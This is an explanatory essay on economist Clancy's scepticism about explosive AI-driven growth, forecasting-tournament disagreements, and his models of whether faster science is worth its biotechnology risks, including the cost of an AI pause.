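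The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's started and ended at 25 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the tournament, found the same pattern in its wider results, with neither side materially changing the other's views after four months of discussion.

These forecasts are not directly comparable with the odds in the debate. One year of growth above 15 percent is much easier to reach than a decade at 20 percent, and the question did not assume that anyone builds AGI. Someone who gave AGI at least a 50 percent chance this century and answered 2.5 percent would be implying that the chance of such a year, if AGI is built, is no more than about 5 percent. By that standard, Clancy is less sceptical than the typical superforecaster, unless superforecasters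 thought AGI was unlikely.

The participants had dozens of questions to answer, so perhaps they had too little time to consider each other's arguments. To test this, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case in a way the other side would accept. Their forecasts did not converge either. This follow-up was mainly about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about growth.

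Clancy thinks the debate has not converged because the arguments on both sides are weak. People start with an estimate and revise it when they get new evidence, but weak evidence shouldn't change it much. He thinks the starting estimates come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. One weak argument he cites is Jones and Tonetti's growth model, which produces either explosive growth or business as usual depending on the assumptions used.

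He admits that this is partly circular, since he could call any argument weak because it failed to persuade. But the numbers give a rough idea of what "weak" means. Moving a forecaster from 5 to 25 percent takes evidence that is about six times as likely if very fast growth is coming as if it isn't. Moving Clancy from 15 percent to Besiroglu's 65 would take a ratio of about ten. Scientists often find evidence that strong, but nobody in the tournament seems to have offered any. The superforecasters responded as if the whole discussion amounted to evidence against fast growth, with a ratio of roughly two to one.

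Clancy's account leaves out that starting beliefs also affect how strong an argument seems. Someone who trusts growth models can treat explosive growth in one of them as real evidence, but the same result barely changes Clancy's mind because he distrusts these models when they are applied to conditions outside past experience. More discussion won't settle this difference.

Others are more hopeful that the camps can agree. Coey thinks they differ largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints, which is a narrower disagreement and easier to resolve. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions that people can already test. Clancy could accept that too, because strong enough evidence should lead people to agree wherever they start. So far, though, each camp can find some support in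 the evidence.

### Solved problems and ordinary growth

The optimists have been right about what AI can do. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning the mathematical olympiad gold that it won in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

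Mathematics is also where Clancy's bottlenecks matter least. A proof needs no raw materials or patients, and a computer can check it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that AI is already speeding up research, but finds that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Adoption is growing quickly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The clearest effects are a surge in data-centre construction and higher prices for inputs such as memory chips. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

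Clancy told 80,000 Hours that rapid AI adoption across many industries would make him take explosive growth more seriously, because his skepticism depends on frictions. A less important sign would be scientific teams shrinking as researchers hand their co-authors' work to AI.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, explains the delay as a "J-curve", in which companies first pay to reorganise their data and working methods and see the benefits later. As Zhao reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, McCrory estimates that today's models, as people now use them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. That would nearly double the usual rate of income growth but still leave it far below 20 percent.

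Economists who expect AI to get much better also tend to forecast single-digit growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. At 4.7 percent a year, people would be twice as rich in 15 years; at 16.6 percent they would be ten times as rich, which few people would predict if asked directly. Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth needs several things to happen together, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever AI automates. They have bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Clancy would probably find their baseline remarkable, since he told 80,000 Hours that even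 5 percent a year would be "crazy".

Anthropic, which builds AI, considers a wider range. Korinek, Charles Jones (of the task model) and colleagues (2026) model three paths for the US economy to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The growth rates in the table come from the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), and the other figures come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

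| Scenario | Annual growth | Share of tasks AI does by 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 4% | 1.6% larger |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 12% | 8.3% larger |
| Extreme | 15.4% | nearly a third | 32% larger |

The growth rates appear to be for the end of the period, because four years at 15.4 percent would leave the economy more than 60 percent larger than four years at 2 percent, not 32 percent larger. The substantial scenario is therefore close to Moll and Imas's baseline, but it reaches that growth rate within a few years. Even the extreme scenario falls short of explosive growth as Besiroglu defined it, and it stops in 2030, so it can't show whether such a pace would last a decade. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that the extreme path would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. The scenarios have no probabilities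 attached, so they don't contradict Moll and Imas, who call 4 to 5 percent a baseline and not a forecast.

The Bennett School article objects that such studies focus on how much AI could produce and rarely examine what people will want from it. Clancy makes a similar point about industries that stop mattering much to GDP once their products become cheap.

Slow growth so far is weak evidence about the original disagreement, which concerns AI that can do most or all of what people do. Both Clancy and Besiroglu would expect small effects today, Clancy because of bottlenecks and Besiroglu because AI has not yet automated much of the economy. Growth could depend heavily on what future systems can do. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that AI able to act on its own would raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points more, on average, than AI that is only a tool. The median is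 lower, at 2.6 points, which suggests a minority of very fast cases pull up the average.

The data are evidence against the view that brilliant AI research would raise national output almost at once. But Clancy's case is also narrower than it was in 2023. The mathematical results show that machines can now do some of the hardest reasoning people know of, so he has to rely more on the bottlenecks that reasoning alone can't remove, such as clinical trials, physical work and regulation.

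## Whether faster science is worth its risks

Clancy's work as a grantmaker led him to ask whether anyone should try to speed up progress, which is a separate question from how fast it can go. When he arrived at Open Philanthropy, some people worried that a programme to accelerate science would also accelerate the invention of new weapons. Like most economists of innovation, Clancy thought science obviously does more good than harm, but he decided to check.

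In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023, revised May 2024), Clancy asks whether faster science still does good if it also brings forward the date when terrorists or lone individuals can engineer pandemics. The report focuses on biotechnology. He told 80,000 Hours that he left out the dangers of AI because academic science is not the main driver of AI, whereas the life sciences are a big part of science. AI appears in the report mostly as a tool that could help untrained people work with dangerous organisms.

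In the interview, Clancy imagined better peer review making science 10 percent faster, which would put it a year ahead after ten years. A cheap genetic engineering kit due in year ten would then arrive in year nine, and people would face an extra year of danger. That year could be decisive if an AI able to stop attacks made with the kit was also due in year ten.

Funders can refuse to pay for dangerous projects, but a reform such as admitting more skilled immigrants speeds up all research. It is also hard to tell in advance which research is dangerous. Demand for video games, for example, encouraged companies to develop the chips that later made large language models possible.

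### One year without science

Clancy measures the value of a year of science by comparing the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. He isn't proposing a pause.

A one-year pause in science would make people slightly poorer. Following an estimate by Charles Jones, Clancy assumes that new technology accounts for half of US growth, or 1 percentage point a year. About 30 percent of that progress, by value, draws directly on science, and he assumes the pause would halve it. Another 50 percent draws on science indirectly and would slow by a fifth. Together these effects reduce technological progress by a quarter, so incomes grow by 0.25 percentage points less for one year and stay about 0.25 percent lower from then on. He also credits science with 56 percent of the rise in life expectancy, so the pause sets survival rates back by about seven months.

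People would feel these losses only much later. Clancy assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in countries such as the United States, and the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. A dangerous technology could spread harm worldwide much sooner, because a pandemic can cross every border within months. He expects the "time of perils" to begin around 2038, and a pause would delay it by a year.

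Clancy explains the trade-off with the example of a parent whose child is born just as the danger begins. In each year of danger, the child has a chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an additional year of danger means an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125 percent through income and 0.261 percent through health. The parent should therefore want science to continue as long as *d* is below about 0.2 percent a year.

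The full model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive now and in the future. A healthy year at today's income counts as 2 units, and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so saving one year of life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year. In simplified form, the value of a year of science is

*W* = *I* + *H* − *d* × *n* × Δ − *d*ₓ × *F*

where

- *I* is the gain from higher incomes;
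- *H* is the gain from longer lives, including the higher incomes people will have by then;
- *d* is the additional chance of dying each year once the time of perils begins;
- *n* is the number of people alive today, about 8 billion;
- Δ is the wellbeing each of them can expect between the start of the danger and the arrival of the benefits;
- *d*ₓ is the yearly chance that an engineered pandemic ends civilization;
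- *F* is the value of the future after the world has changed beyond prediction.

*I* and *H* also shrink as *d* rises, because fewer people live to enjoy the gains. In Clancy's exact formula, *F* counts only if humanity survives that long, but at the risks he considers, the chance that it does is about 99 percent or higher.

Clancy discounts the future by 2 percent a year because he assumes that each year brings a 2 percent chance of a change so large that past trends no longer help predict what a policy will do. He doesn't think future people matter less. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that chance, and extinction or a break in economic growth accounts for the rest. A benefit that arrives in 74 years therefore counts for only 22 percent of its full value. Without the 1.6 points for AI, it would count for about 75 percent, so someone who doubts that AI will transform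 the world soon should value today's science more highly.

### Two very different forecasts

The estimates of danger come from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which up to 89 superforecasters and only 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions about pandemics. Clancy adjusted their answers to leave out futures in which AI transforms the economy or some other disaster strikes first. After this adjustment, superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100 at 4.2 percent, and the experts put it at 14.6 percent. Both groups expected the yearly risk to rise after 2030 and fall again after 2050.

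Turning these answers into death rates took more assumptions, for example that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 percent of people kill 2 percent on average. The superforecasters' figures then imply additional deaths equal to covid-19's 2021 death toll about every 48 years, while the experts' figures imply that many every two and a half years.

The returns in this table compare a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They leave out the loss of the long-run future if civilization ends, which the last two rows cover.

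| | No new danger | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional yearly chance of dying | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 0 | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Return, simple health model | 331 | 326 | 239 |
| Return, realistic health model | 69 | 68 | 48 |
| Future value at which science stops being worth it, simple model | – | 91,000 years | 470 years |
| The same, realistic model | – | 19,000 years | 95 years |

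In the simple model, population grows forever, and losing a year of science permanently slows its growth. In the realistic model, the number of births is fixed, health gains shrink over time, and population levels off at around 13 billion. Clancy prefers the realistic model and settles on a return of about 60.

Deaths alone would reduce the return to zero only if the additional chance of dying reached 0.13 to 0.15 percent a year, more than three times what the experts expect. That is equivalent to a biological attack killing half of humanity roughly every 320 years. When the danger starts also makes little difference. If it began next year, the return under the experts' forecasts would fall from 239 to 227 in the simple model.

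Clancy's preferred return was 220 in his first version, according to *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, his 2024 summary for the Effective Altruism Forum. In that version, the danger and the benefits began at the same time. Version 2 corrected this by having the danger begin before the benefits, and the returns stayed positive but were much lower. The earlier danger can't explain most of the drop, because the realistic model in version 2 gives a return of only 69 even with no danger. The longer wait for benefits probably explains more of it. Discounted at 2 percent a year, a benefit loses two-thirds of its value if it arrives 54 years later.

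Even a return of 60 is modest for a philanthropist. One commenter on the summary pointed out that Open Philanthropy had looked for returns of 1,000 or more in its health and wellbeing grants. Clancy's case for the programme is that it tries to improve science as well as pay for more of it. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, he told 80,000 Hours, so a $1 billion effort that made science 10 percent more effective (a number he made up for illustration) would be like adding $36 billion. At about $70 of social value per dollar, that is worth some $2.5 trillion.

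### When extinction decides the answer

The possible end of civilization matters far more than the other deaths. Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. In the realistic model, a year of science is worth about 11 days of that wellbeing, or 8 days under the experts' forecasts. Faster science does harm if the added chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future, exceeds that amount.

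If the future is worth 1,000 years of the present, faster science is worth its risks only if the extinction risk is below roughly 1 in 33,000 a year. Superforecasters put the risk at 1 in 625,000, which is low enough, but experts put it at 1 in 4,375, which is too high. Someone who believes the experts and expects humanity to flourish for even a few more centuries should not want science to go faster.

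Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. He notes that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. He also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, at 0.14 percent by 2100, while the least worried third put it at 0.01 percent, even though these risks are unrelated to AI. Pessimistic people may be drawn to studying catastrophes, and they don't get the regular corrections that forecasters get.

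His evidence on track records is much weaker. In a 2014 project, experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently one took place. But even if the experts were right to expect 2.75 attacks, there would be one or none about a quarter of the time, assuming attacks are independent.

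Even if the experts are right about the danger, Clancy sees a 50 percent chance that it is too late for slower science to help. The necessary discoveries may already be published, and AI or some other technology could make them easy to use. He also sees a 50 percent chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by finding defences sooner. Researchers do respond quickly to emergencies, and about 5 percent of new papers published after May 2020 were related to covid-19. Multiplying the 25 percent chance that the experts are right by the 50 percent chance that each of these possibilities is false leaves a chance of about 6 percent that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

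In the model, the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early makes it about 2 percent longer. To make up for that, a year of better science would have to improve defences enough to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Clancy estimates that it would cut the risk by 0.26 percent, based on how much science reduces ordinary mortality.

Clancy admits that a 94 percent chance that science does good isn't enough to show that faster science is worth its risks, because the losses in the other 6 percent could be enormous. He prefers not to calculate an overall answer, since he distrusts models far from historical experience, but a rough one can be worked out from his numbers. A 6 percent chance that the experts' extinction risk applies gives an average risk of about 1 in 70,000 a year. The benefit is about ten days of world wellbeing, so faster science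 would do harm on balance if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of the present. This estimate leaves out the chance that faster science makes extinction less likely, which would raise the threshold.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had three experts examine the report, including its economic and pandemic assumptions, and Clancy replied in detail. Habryka, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, strongly objected to the discount rate, arguing that it implies people 10,000 years ago should have given up all of present civilization for a slightly better meal. Others replied that those people could not have predicted how their choices would affect us, which is close to Clancy's own reason for discounting. Habryka answered that extinction is the exception, because its effects on the distant future are easy to predict.

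Clancy's calculation partly allows for this, since it sets no discount rate for *F* and lets readers choose how much the future is worth. Habryka's other point, about people settling in space, is harder to answer. If their number grows a thousandfold, 19 years of that future would be worth 19,000 years of the present, and even the superforecasters' risk would be too high to justify faster science. One can doubt that value grows in proportion to population or, as Clancy does, refuse to base the decision on remote possibilities. He would pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with a little more weight on speed, and make exceptions for unusually dangerous research, such as work that makes viruses more harmful.

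### A trillion dollars and the case against an AI pause

In April 2026, Clancy published a trillion-dollar estimate of the value of one year of US growth at 2.1 instead of 2 percent. The estimate does not account for risk. Income per person is about $90,000, so the extra tenth of a point gives each person $90 more every year, even after growth returns to its usual rate. The average American is about 40 and has 25 years left to work. Ninety dollars times 25 years times 340 million people is $765 billion.

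The rest of the gain comes from health. American life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years every year. If progress is 5 percent faster for a year, people gain an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. US health officials value a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the low end, 1.8 days are worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion for the country, which brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. At the high end, the total would be about $3.3 trillion.

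Clancy admits that he treats the $90 as fixed although the economy keeps growing, and that he ignores people not yet born and the lower value of money that arrives later. His fuller model corrects for these shortcuts and also gives $1.2 trillion. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), that model covers 300 years and measures the gain as the amount of cash that, if paid today, would make people as well off as the faster growth would.

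The estimate is not about AI, but in June 2026 Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, used it to argue against pausing AI development. In a post quoted by Marginal Revolution (2026), Krier wrote that a pause would give up enormous value over time, prolong poverty and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances. He accepted that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but wanted a high standard of evidence for it. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast objected that such calculations leave out long-run costs.

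The philosopher Toby Ord had made a general version of that objection in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which argues that whether faster progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose progress moves ahead by a year. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people get an additional year at the most advanced level they would have reached. But if some invention will end humanity, the end comes a year sooner.

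Clancy's earlier report does include this risk, but only for biotechnology, and participants in the tournament thought AI was more dangerous than engineered pathogens. At his figure of $282,000 per year of life, the remaining lives of 340 million Americans, averaging about 40 years each, are worth some $3.8 quadrillion. A pause that reduced growth by a tenth of a point for one year, at a cost of $1.2 trillion, would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by about 1 in 3,000. If it reduced growth by a full point, it would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 300.
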